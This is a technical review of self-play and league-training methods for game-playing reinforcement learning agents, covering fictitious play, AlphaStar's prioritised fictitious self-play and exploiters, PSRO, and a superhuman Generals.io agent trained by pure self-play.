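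2 / (3√t)

Getting it down to 0.001 takes about 444,000 rounds, in a game with three moves.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability after t rounds always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, so that halving it takes at most four times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which halving it takes eight times as many. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed that there is no limit to how small the exponent can be. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions in which exploitability shrinks only as t^(−1/k). In their 76-action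 game, halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to converge slowly, and convergence may be faster in StarCraft II, but Robinson's theorem alone doesn't guarantee that players will get close to equilibrium within a limited computing budget.

### What the neural version loses

Robinson's guarantee covers the average of all past policies, but not the latest policy. In the example above, the latest policy is always a single move, so an opponent who knows that move wins every game. To use the average in a real match, a program has to either pick one past version at random before the game and play as that version to the end, or train a network to imitate the mixture.

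*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapted fictitious play to games with many steps. Its agents use reinforcement learning to find each best response and supervised learning, which imitates recorded behavior, to model the average of their past strategies. The method still converges if the best responses are only approximate, provided that their errors shrink to zero over the rounds. Training a neural network does not guarantee this. For example, an agent that never discovers how to use aircraft will not find the best response to an opponent who is weak against them, however long it trains.

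Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built an agent with two neural networks. A best-response network learns to beat the other players, and an average network learns to imitate everything the best-response network has done since training began. They tested the agent on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, where it approached equilibrium but had an exploitability of 0.06. The average network learned from a memory that held a random sample of the agent's whole history. When the memory held only recent play, training diverged.

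The method also takes a lot of computation, because every round of fictitious play requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Rudolph and colleagues questioned whether this is worthwhile. In 7,000 training runs on five games, they found that Heinrich and Silver's method and other game-theoretic methods did not outperform well-tuned self-play with PPO or two similar algorithms. One likely reason is that the researchers used a larger entropy bonus than is usual for single-agent problems. In rock-paper-scissors, such a bonus pulls the policy back towards an even mixture whenever it leans towards one move, which counteracts the cycle. Their games were variants of liar's dice, tic-tac-toe and Hex, which are far smaller than Dota 2, and they tested only the original form of neural fictitious play. Still, the result makes it less surprising that the Generals.io agent could later train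 against only its current self.

### OpenAI Five's opponents

For the 20% of training games that OpenAI Five played against past versions, the training program gave each past version i a quality score q_i and chose it with probability

p_i = e^(q_i) / (e^(q_1) + e^(q_2) + … + e^(q_N))

where N is the number of past versions. Every ten iterations it added the current agent to the pool, with a score equal to the highest already there. If the past version won a game, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the program lowered the score:

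q_i ← q_i − η / (N p_i), with η = 0.01

Dividing by p_i makes up for how seldom the agent meets an unlikely opponent. Version i comes up with probability p_i and loses with probability w_i, the current agent's win rate against it, so its score falls on average by

p_i × w_i × η / (N p_i) = η w_i / N

for each game against the pool. The rate of decline therefore depends on how often the agent beats that version, however rarely they meet. With 100 past versions, take one that the agent always beats and another that it beats half the time. If they start level, their scores are 1 apart after 20,000 games against the pool, and the agent then meets the harder opponent about 2.7 times as often.

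Scores never rise, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others continue to drop. The old version's share of the games then recovers, but slowly if its score was already far below the rest.

Berner and colleagues also used the scores as a rough measure of progress. When older versions quickly dropped out of use, the agent had found ways to beat them. Later in the period they examined, the agent's opponents came from much further back in training, and they took this as a sign that improvement had slowed.

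### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The simplest way to bring fictitious play into AlphaStar's training would be to draw past opponents with equal probability. Vinyals and colleagues found that this wasted many games on opponents that the learner already beat almost every time. Their alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), draws opponent B from a pool of frozen agents with probability

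f(x_B) / [sum of f(x_C) over every agent C in the pool]

where x_B is the learner's estimated win rate against B. The function f sets the priorities, and AlphaStar uses two versions of it:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

With three past opponents and p = 2, the shares are:

| Learner's win rate | Equal probability | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
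| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The weights in the (1 − x)² column are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by their total, 0.90, gives the shares. Setting p to 0 would restore equal probabilities, and raising it concentrates the games on the hardest opponents.

AlphaStar normally uses f_hard because a learner can have a high average win rate and still lose badly to a particular opponent. Suppose the learner beats 99 past opponents in 90% of games and always loses to one more. Choosing opponents with equal probability gives that opponent 1% of the games, so the learner can almost ignore it. Weighting them by (1 − x)² gives it about half. However, an agent may learn little from an opponent that always beats it. The alternative, f_var, favors opponents near the learner's own level. AlphaStar uses it for main agents that are struggling and for exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses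 in the others.

AlphaStar's main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% playing against all past players in the league, sampled using PFSP. The other 15% were against past exploiters and past main agents they could no longer beat, or were more self-play if there were no such opponents. AlphaStar therefore played past opponents much more often than OpenAI Five, which did so in 20% of its games. It also departed further from the theory, because Robinson's theorem applies to best responses against the plain average of past strategies, and PFSP deliberately weights past opponents unequally.

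### What self-play forgot

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. For each, they measured the agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| Half current self, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
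| PFSP only | 1,273 | 70% |
| All past versions with equal probability | 1,143 | 69% |

The agent trained on the mixture is rated only 21 points above the self-play agent, a lead that predicts barely more than an even match. The two differ more in their results against their hardest past opponents (last column). At a typical point in training, the self-play agent lost more often than not to at least one earlier version of itself, while the agent trained on the mixture won 71% of games against its hardest past opponent.

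The two methods that trained only against past versions preserved the agent's old skills about as well as the mixture did, but their ratings were lower, by 267 points with PFSP and by 397 points when past versions were chosen with equal probability. Unlike a current copy, many past versions are too weak to challenge the agent. PFSP's smaller loss supports the view that easy games were part of the problem.

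The forgetting was mild compared with the rock-paper-scissors example, in which the agent loses every game against some past version of itself. The tests had the same narrow setup as the ones on human data. All four agents also used that data in training, including through a penalty for drifting away from human play, which probably limited the self-play agent's forgetting. An agent without that penalty might go through wider cycles.

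### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are more common at some levels of play than at others, so an agent may not need a large stock of old opponents throughout training. They arrange a game's strategies by height, from weakest to strongest, and use the width at each height to show how much cycling occurs among strategies of similar strength. They expect games that people enjoy to be shaped like a spinning top, because there are few ways to lose to everyone and few ways to play superbly, but many middling styles that each beat some opponents and lose to others.

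"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a huge number of strategies at intermediate skill levels that beat one another in cycles. In the proof, two programs use harmless early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then look up the agreed winner in a table. The designated loser then loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, so if each player can send n bits before the result is settled, the game has a cycle of about 2^n strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2, the paper puts n at 36,000 or more. No one trying to win would play like this, so the proof does not show how often training runs into cycles, or whether they become rare at the highest skill levels.

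Czarnecki and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 programs for each of several small board games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. They computed an equilibrium among the programs, set aside the ones it used as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster indicates many strategies that counter one another, and the largest clusters were at middling strength. They then simulated learning against a limited population of opponents, replacing the oldest opponent at each step with a program that beat the population on average. Runs with small populations cycled, but almost all runs with populations above a critical size reached the strongest programs.

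*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling at middle ratings. Like the board games in the original study, xiangqi is turn-based and players can see the whole board. Czarnecki and colleagues examined only one small game with hidden cards, a three-card form of poker, and it did not show the shape. It resembled Blotto, a game about dividing forces among battlefields, in which the clusters keep growing as play gets stronger. This is a serious gap in applying the account to StarCraft II, where players must also guess what an opponent is hiding.

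AlphaStar's results fit the account only loosely. The account implies that an agent that starts out strong needs fewer past opponents, and AlphaStar, which began by imitating people, did reach nearly its full rating through self-play alone. But the 46% figure is an average over training, so it cannot show whether forgetting peaked at intermediate skill and then declined.

In the finished league, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three Protoss agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 200 cycles involved only main agents, and about 3,000,000 included at least one exploiter. Exploiters were more numerous, but that explains only part of the difference. Even if just one saved agent in ten were a main agent, groups of three with an exploiter would outnumber groups of only main agents by about 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio among cycles was 15,000 to 1. The main agents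 were stronger, as the account requires, but they had also trained specifically to beat their predecessors, which removes cycles at any level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that the league's data reflect how AlphaStar was trained more than the structure of StarCraft II.

A sharper counterexample comes from Go, where an adversary trained by Wang, Gleave and colleagues beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle runs from amateur level to far above the best humans, so the narrow top did not keep KataGo from losing to a weak strategy. The spinning-top account allows for such cases because it ranks whole clusters of strategies, and a single weak strategy can still beat a strong one. An agent that trains only against its past versions will meet such an opponent only if one of those versions happened to play that way.

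## League training with exploiters

AlphaStar's league is a growing population of current and frozen agents. Opponents in the league include both past versions of agents and exploiters. Exploiters train to beat other league members, even with strategies that would fail against any other opponent.

### Who plays whom

Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. All began as copies of networks trained to imitate human players, and all used the same learning rule. The three types differed in their opponents, in when the league saved a frozen copy of them, and in whether they were then reset to the imitation network.

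| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or older ones if they are losing too often | All past players |
| League saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
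| Return to imitation network | Never | After every saved copy | After a saved copy, with 25% probability |

Where the table lists past players, PFSP selects which ones an agent plays against. Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

When a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it also plays some games against older main agents close to its own level. League exploiters look for strategies that no league member can beat. Main exploiters never train against league exploiters.

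Resetting an exploiter to the imitation network restores a broad range of human openings, so its next search can lead to a different attack. Without the reset, it might keep refining one attack that already works. Main agents keep their parameters because they have to build up counters to everything the exploiters have found.

The run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Each of the twelve agents used 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, and played 16,000 games at a time. A central program estimated how often each player beat every other and used the estimates to choose matches. Only the three main agents were meant for use against people. The other nine, which used three-quarters of the chips, were there to produce opponents for them.

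### From weakness to repair

Suppose AlphaStar's main agents didn't build detectors, which reveal invisible enemies, until late in the game. If they rarely attacked one another with invisible units, self-play wouldn't train them to build detectors earlier.

A main exploiter starts from human play, which includes such attacks. At first it loses nearly every game against the current main agents, so it also practises on older ones. In some games it attacks early, by chance, with Dark Templar, invisible Protoss soldiers, and it usually wins. The learning rule makes the attack more frequent, and within a day the exploiter beats all three main agents in 75% of games. The league then saves a frozen copy and resets the exploiter.

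The main agents can now draw this copy as an opponent. Suppose the pool holds 100 other players, the Protoss main agent beats each of them in 90% of games and the copy in 25%, and PFSP weights each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the main agent's win rate against it. The copy's weight is then 0.75², or about 0.56, while each of the others has a weight of 0.01. The main agent therefore meets the copy in 36% of its PFSP games, compared with about 1% if every opponent were equally likely.

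Games in which the main agent builds a detector early now go better than its value function predicts, so it learns to build them more often. When it wins 60% of games against the new player, that player's share of its games drops to 14%, and at 90% the share is back to 1%. If the main agent later forgets how to counter this player, the share rises again. The main agent also keeps playing the other current main agents, which take advantage when it puts too many resources into detectors, so training favors a counter that uses few resources.

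Meanwhile, the reset exploiter starts searching again, and its training favors other strategies because the Dark Templar attack no longer wins many games. The frozen copy may be a poor player that loses to any opponent with detectors, but it was still useful to the league because it exposed a weakness in other agents.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues compared leagues with and without exploiters:

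| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Imagine a game in which each side secretly picks one of its agents and the two agents then play. If P_ij is the probability that agent i of league A beats agent j of league B, the measure for league A is

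RPP = sum over all i and j of p_i × P_ij × q_j

where p and q are the two sides' probabilities of picking each agent at the Nash equilibrium of this picking game.

Suppose A's specialist beats B's first agent every time but beats its second only 20% of the time, while A's generalist beats the first 40% of the time and the second 60%. At equilibrium, A picks the specialist in 20% of games and B picks its first agent in 40%. A then wins 52% of games whichever agent B picks. Adding many weak agents to either league would not change this result, because neither side would ever pick them, but it would change a plain average of win rates.

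Adding the two kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo by 284 points, about twice the 140 points they gained from the summaries of human strategies. Relative population performance also rose, from 6% to 62%, but this increase is harder to interpret. The measure allows a league's exploiters to play as well as its main agents, so some of the increase may come from the exploiters' strength rather than from better main agents.

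The experiment had the same narrow setup as the tests on human data, with one map, one match-up and 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full run. The Elo test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, so main agents that had trained with league exploiters were more likely to have met similar play. Leagues with exploiters also train more agents and probably used more computation. The experiment does not show how well the main agents would have done with the same computation but no exploiters.

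### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a more general method for growing a population of policies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeats four steps:

1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only move is to choose a policy, and compute a mixture of policies for each player.
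3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table and start again.

PSRO becomes a different training method depending on how the mixture is chosen. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the version of self-play that cycled through rock, paper and scissors. Weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives a neural version of an older algorithm called double oracle.

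In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock alone and then add paper, the best response to rock. With only rock and paper allowed, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so double oracle adds scissors. With all three moves allowed, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which has zero exploitability. Double oracle therefore solves the game after two best responses, while fictitious play approaches the equilibrium gradually.

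Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy to the table first, as it did even in rock-paper-scissors. As with fictitious play, the guarantee also depends on the quality of the best responses. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that learning them takes a lot of data and may still produce poor ones, especially in complex tasks. If training misses a winning reply, the mixture looks like an equilibrium when it isn't one.

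Filling in the table takes a lot of computation too, because each new policy has to play the existing ones. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main use of computation and proposes a way to avoid them. In Lanctot and colleagues' basic version, each new policy also starts learning from scratch, so it may have to relearn how to play the game before it can learn anything new. They proposed training a fixed number of generations in parallel, which loses some accuracy.

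AlphaStar's main agents are never reset, and they don't train against an equilibrium mixture. An equilibrium mixture may give no weight to a player that can still beat the newest policy. For example, if paper beats every other policy in the table, the equilibrium is paper alone. The next policy then trains only against paper, which does nothing to maintain its defences against other policies. Lanctot and colleagues addressed this problem by giving every policy a small minimum probability. PFSP addresses it more directly by giving a large weight to any player that beats the main agent, even if other players beat that player.

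PSRO produces a mixture of policies, from which a player draws one before each game. AlphaStar's league instead produces a single network for each race, which has to be able to play all the replies itself. A single network is convenient to use but has no equilibrium guarantee.

Some projects combine PSRO with league training. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained agents for simulated eleven-a-side football, using PSRO to build up a population quickly and then switching to a league. They started each new PSRO policy from the previous one, which saved time but made the policies play in similar styles. They varied the shaped rewards to restore some diversity and left out league exploiters to save computation.

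### Exploiters that fall behind

As AlphaStar's training went on, its main exploiters performed worse. Vinyals and colleagues took this, along with the main agents' improving results against a separate set of test strategies, as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But a main exploiter was reset to imitating humans about once a day, while the main agents kept what they had learned over up to six weeks. An exploiter might have failed because the main agents had few weaknesses left, or because a day was too short to find them.

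Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent favored the second explanation in *TStarBot-X* (2020). They examined AlphaStar's published results and found that its main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents as training proceeded. They concluded that the computation would have been better used elsewhere. The league exploiters, which kept their parameters for about two days on average, did continue to improve.

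The Tencent team had run into the problem when it tried to reproduce the league. Its system generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and trained only for Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map. Training each exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to threaten the main agent. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units.

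In response, Han and colleagues let a new exploiter continue from an old one that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent, which means the old one's strategy is promising but unfinished. If several old exploiters qualify, the new one continues from the one closest to 50%, and if none does, it returns to its starting network. Some exploiters also begin from networks that imitate a particular kind of human play, such as using flying units or attacking early with workers, so they don't have to discover that strategy from a general starting point.

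The final run lasted 57 days with one main agent and eight exploiters, and ended with 583 players in the league. The exploiters remained competitive throughout. On the last day, the main agent won more than half of its games against every earlier player except a few of the newest exploiters. It won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master or Grandmaster, although 24 of the wins came against two Masters who were not playing their usual race.

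Besides adding the new exploiters, Han and colleagues wrote rules to guide the main agent, such as building air defences after seeing enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days, they also penalised agents for moving too far from their own recent versions. In separate week-long experiments, the new exploiters alone hardly raised the relative population performance of the whole league, but clearly raised it for the main agents. Adding the penalty brought a further large improvement. These results are evidence that the new exploiters help, but they don't show that the exploiters caused the full run's success.

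### Making exploiters learn faster

An exploiter has an unusual advantage over other learners: its opponent is another program in the same system, with its own estimates of how the game is going. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use these estimates as extra reward. Before the game ends, the exploiter receives at each step

r − αγ × max over a of Q_main(s′, a)

where r is the ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and Q_main(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its own future reward if it takes action a there. The worse the main agent rates its best option, the more the exploiter earns. The weight α is small, so that winning remains the main aim. The researchers also subtract a constant to keep the extra reward from being positive, since otherwise an exploiter could collect it indefinitely by prolonging a favorable position.

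They tested the method on duels between sword-fighting knights in Ubisoft's game *For Honor*, using one main agent and one main exploiter at a time. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of its duels. In about 100 hours, the new method produced 16 finished exploiters, compared with 13 for ordinary win-or-lose reward. The resulting main agent won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent whose exploiters had trained with win-or-lose reward. It also won 66% and 70% of its duels against two main agents whose exploiters had received shaped rewards.

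These figures come from the best of three runs for each method, and those runs were compared only with one another. The method also relies on the main agent's estimate of who is winning. If the agent wrongly estimates that it is ahead, the extra reward discourages the exploiter from creating the positions in which the agent overestimates its chances. The reward for actually winning can correct this, but only after the exploiter has won from such positions often enough.

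### Telling exploiters where to look

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ROA-Star, a system that gives its exploiters specific strategies to try. It does this with summaries of human games like those that guide AlphaStar's main agents. AlphaStar's exploiters did not use these summaries and searched freely, starting from the imitation network.

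ROA-Star's exploiters search in two new ways. In the first, the exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and receives a strategy with which that agent already wins often. Practising only this strategy until the next reset can expose errors in how the main agent handles individual fights. In the second, the exploiter starts from the imitation network and receives a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out and that the league has probably hardly explored. After a reset, an exploiter uses the first method 30% of the time and the second 50%, and searches freely the other 20%.

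AlphaStar's reward for following a build order let agents earn most of the points by making the common units and skipping the few that made the strategy work. To train exploiters on neglected strategies, Huang and colleagues stopped rewarding the build order after the first mistake and added a training signal that pushed the agent towards the correct next unit or building. They tested this on six neglected build orders. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never produced the last item, even when they had completed all the earlier ones. With the new method, exploiters that got that far produced the last item between 50% and 80% of the time.

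The team also trained a network to predict what the opponent was hiding, gave its internal summary to the agents, and rewarded scouting that improved the predictions. In Protoss-against-Protoss games, it compared the main agents after five days by their win rate against whichever of the other versions was hardest for them:

| Training method | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Re-implemented AlphaStar | 6% |
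| With randomly assigned strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| With prediction of the opponent | 19% |
| With the two new kinds of search | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with prediction and both kinds of search | 50% |

Assigning strategies at random helped, but choosing them deliberately helped more. Prediction contributed about as much as the new searches, which suggests that finding a weakness is only part of the problem. A main agent that has learned the right reply must still detect in time when to use it.

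After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player in both leagues. The re-implemented AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star averaged 84%, with a minimum of 44%. The relative population performance of ROA-Star's league against AlphaStar's was 78%.

The 1% result helps to decide between the two explanations for the decline of exploiters. Exploiters in the re-implemented league also became less effective as training went on, yet its main agent still had a severe weakness. The opponent that exposed this weakness probably came from ROA-Star's league, since the main agent's own exploiters were no longer very effective against it. At least in this smaller copy, then, the exploiters declined even though the main agent could still be exploited. The original AlphaStar trained for 44 days, with over four times as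 many steps per second, and may have had fewer such weaknesses.

### Smaller leagues and missed weaknesses

Several systems from 2026 keep a pool of past opponents but do not train exploiters alongside the main agent. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from past versions of the agent and the rest from 20 fixed policies, including four that drive for the fastest lap and ignore other racers. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains pursuing drones and their target separately, each against a growing pool of the other side's past policies. Half the games are against the latest opponent, and half are against opponents chosen by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). Such pools take less compute than AlphaStar's league, but they have no agents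 that are continually trained to find new weaknesses.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests the value of that search on a small scale. A group of agents has to keep a free rider from taking more than its share of a resource. An unprotected group scores 6 on the paper's scale of exploitability. Groups trained against one fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, while groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. The fixed adversary always claimed the resource, so groups training against it could not learn when resistance was worthwhile.

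In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents for the fighting game *Street Fighter II* with several methods, including PSRO and a version of AlphaStar's league. The agents saw only the screen and had no human games to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that both methods made agents more robust than training against the game's built-in opponents did. Yet when the researchers froze the best league agent and trained a new exploiter against it with PPO, the exploiter won about 94% of the games. This shows that an agent can still lose to an ordinary learning algorithm after league training, but it doesn't measure AlphaStar's exploitability, because the researchers' league was far smaller.

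A league can repair only the weaknesses that its own exploiters find, and AlphaStar's exploiters searched under tight limits. They started from human play, had a day or two before a typical reset, and faced main agents that kept changing. An agent trained this way can remain weak even to strategies that people already know. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in some of its published ladder games with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the enemy base early in the game. It is unclear from the games whether the exploiters never made this attack work or the main agent failed to learn a reliable reply. Someone who obtains a frozen copy of an agent can search without these limits, starting from any policy and training against a fixed opponent for as long as their computing budget allows.

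## Superhuman play without a league

In June 2026, Straka and colleagues reported that their Generals.io agent had reached superhuman play without a league. In every training game, the current network played both sides. The agent trained without past opponents, exploiters or human games to imitate, and its only reward came from winning or losing. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

An earlier agent for the same game, zero v3, needed much more help. Straka (2026) describes in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* how he built it for his master's thesis. It first imitated 16,320 games by strong players, which brought it into the top 150 on the ladder. Plain self-play then made it extremely aggressive. It reached the top 100, but people who knew how to defend could beat it. Straka added shaped reward for land, soldiers and castles (fortified cells that produce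 soldiers) and a pool of three past versions as opponents, and zero v3 climbed into the top 25. He thinks the shaped reward probably accounted for most of that climb.

Straka blamed a lack of training data. His first simulator produced about 3,500 steps a second, and zero v3 learned from only 143 million samples. The new simulator runs entire games on the GPU, at more than 40 million frames a second when the moves are random. By the time the new agent joined the ladder, it had generated about 80 billion moves, several hundred times zero v3's sample count.

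### One network on both sides

The new policy is a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of its input. It divides the map into patches of 3 by 3 cells and also receives the history of the opponent's total land and army. Although the agent learned without human games, people chose what it remembers. Hand-designed inputs record which cells it has seen, where it last saw enemy soldiers and how long ago that was, whereas OpenAI Five had a learned memory in the form of an LSTM.

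The learning algorithm is PPO with an entropy bonus. The discount factor is 1, so a win counts the same whenever it comes. Straka found that with a lower discount factor, a losing agent stalled to postpone its defeat and a winning agent took risks to finish sooner.

The network learned something about hidden information from the reward for winning alone. Straka and colleagues examined one of its attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input it draws on. After the agent had met the enemy but before it had found the enemy general, this head's strongest focus was within one patch of the general on 79% of turns. Random guessing would come that close 12% of the time. The measurement doesn't show whether the policy uses this information to choose its moves.

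### Starting close together

Two players who move at random on a full-sized map almost never capture each other's generals, so an untrained agent gets hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started with maps with the generals only 2–6 steps apart. Each time the agent won at least 60% of its test games against a player making random moves, they increased the distance, first to 4–8 steps, then 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28, the range for full-sized games.

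A random player is easy to beat, so this curriculum mainly gets learning started. It also requires much less knowledge of the game than AlphaStar's summaries of human strategies. None of the ablations removes the curriculum, so they don't show how much it contributed.

### Averaging the parameters

The agent on the ladder did not use the latest parameters from training. It used a running average, which the program updated after each iteration (one round of collecting games and learning from them):

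θ_avg ← 0.999 θ_avg + 0.001 θ

Here θ is the current set of parameters. The last 1,000 iterations make up about 63% of the average, and older ones count for progressively less. Training continues from θ, so the averaging changes only which policy is used for play afterwards.

Straka and colleagues compared the two policies in three large training runs, with 500 games every 1,000 iterations. The averaged policy was weaker at first because it still contained parameters from the start of training. From iteration 4,000 it was ahead in every test in every run, by 65 Elo on average, or about 59% of games won. By iteration 39,000 the lead had shrunk to 32 Elo, or about 55% of games won.

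The researchers suggest that the average retains ways of handling opponents that the current policy no longer meets, which would give it some of the benefit of fictitious play. But averaging parameters is not the same as averaging policies, and Robinson's convergence theorem doesn't cover parameter averaging. The average also reflects only a small part of the run, since parameters from 10,000 iterations ago have practically no weight. A simpler explanation is that averaging smooths out the noise of individual updates. The tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the averaged policy played only against the latest policy from the same run.

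### Training on a quarter of the moves

Many games continue long after one side has effectively won. Moves in these positions have advantages close to zero, so the network learns little from them. After each round of games, the program therefore ranks all moves by the absolute value of their estimated advantage, so that surprisingly bad moves rank as high as surprisingly good ones, and trains on the top 25%.

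To test this filter, Straka and colleagues trained five agents at each of four settings, for 24 hours on one GPU each. The table gives average results:

| Moves kept | Iterations in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo after about 4,400 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,557 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,855 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,827 |
| All | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,748 |

Filtering helped mainly by making each iteration faster. An iteration took about 9 seconds at the 25% setting and 20 seconds without filtering, so the program could use the time saved to play more games. The advantage was much less clear after equal numbers of iterations, and therefore equal amounts of play.

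The 25% setting was also the least reliable. Three of its five runs finished above every other run in the experiment, but one finished below all the unfiltered runs. The researchers chose it for the final agent because it had done best during development, but don't claim it is the best setting.

### Shaped reward helps less over time

Straka and colleagues also tested whether shaped reward would still help. They trained four pairs of agents on smaller maps and gave one agent in each pair a bonus for gaining soldiers and land relative to the opponent. The bonus equaled the change in a score for the game situation. This form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

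After 24 hours, the agents with shaped reward led by about 150 Elo. After 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to 93 Elo, but the pairs differed widely. Two were practically level, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 Elo. Shaping thus sped up learning, as it did in Dota 2. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow further at that scale. They did not train a full-sized agent with shaped reward, and such an agent might have been stronger than the final one.

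### Two months on the public ladder

From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the agent played on the public one-on-one ladder under two accounts, with its parameters frozen. It ran on a laptop without a GPU and, like its opponents, could make one move per turn. The matchmaker assigned its games. According to Straka, the two strongest human opponents knew they were playing a bot.

The agent was first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against humans, its results were:

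| Opponent's rating | Wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 263–67 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 198–37 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% |

Straka and colleagues extended the agent's records against the two highest-rated humans to 20 September. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The second result is weaker evidence, because a player equal to shimatetsu would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

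The agent had a winning record against all 24 opponents who played it at least ten times. The closest was 12–9. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness in the same frozen policy, but lost nearly three-quarters of them. This rules out a reliable winning strategy that Mithraaaa found early and used throughout, though there could still be one that nobody tried.

The agent also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, losing the other because of a connection failure, and all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a strong bot with hand-written rules. Straka later wrote that others were building on the published simulator and agent, that some of their agents were arguably ahead of his, and that his had dropped to second place on the ladder.

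### How certain is first place?

The official ratings favor active players. A player's rating is the site's estimate of their skill minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty falls as a player completes more games, and the agent played far more than its closest rivals. The site doesn't publish the uncertainty values, and some people use several accounts.

Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 valid ranked games from the two months, combined accounts whose owners had confirmed that they belonged together, and gave all 14,616 players the same starting rating. They then processed the games in order, using

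new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A large K makes the rating depend mostly on recent games, while a small K gives it a longer memory. The agent came first at all three values they tried, leading by 154 Elo at K = 10, 137 at K = 20 and 156 at K = 40.

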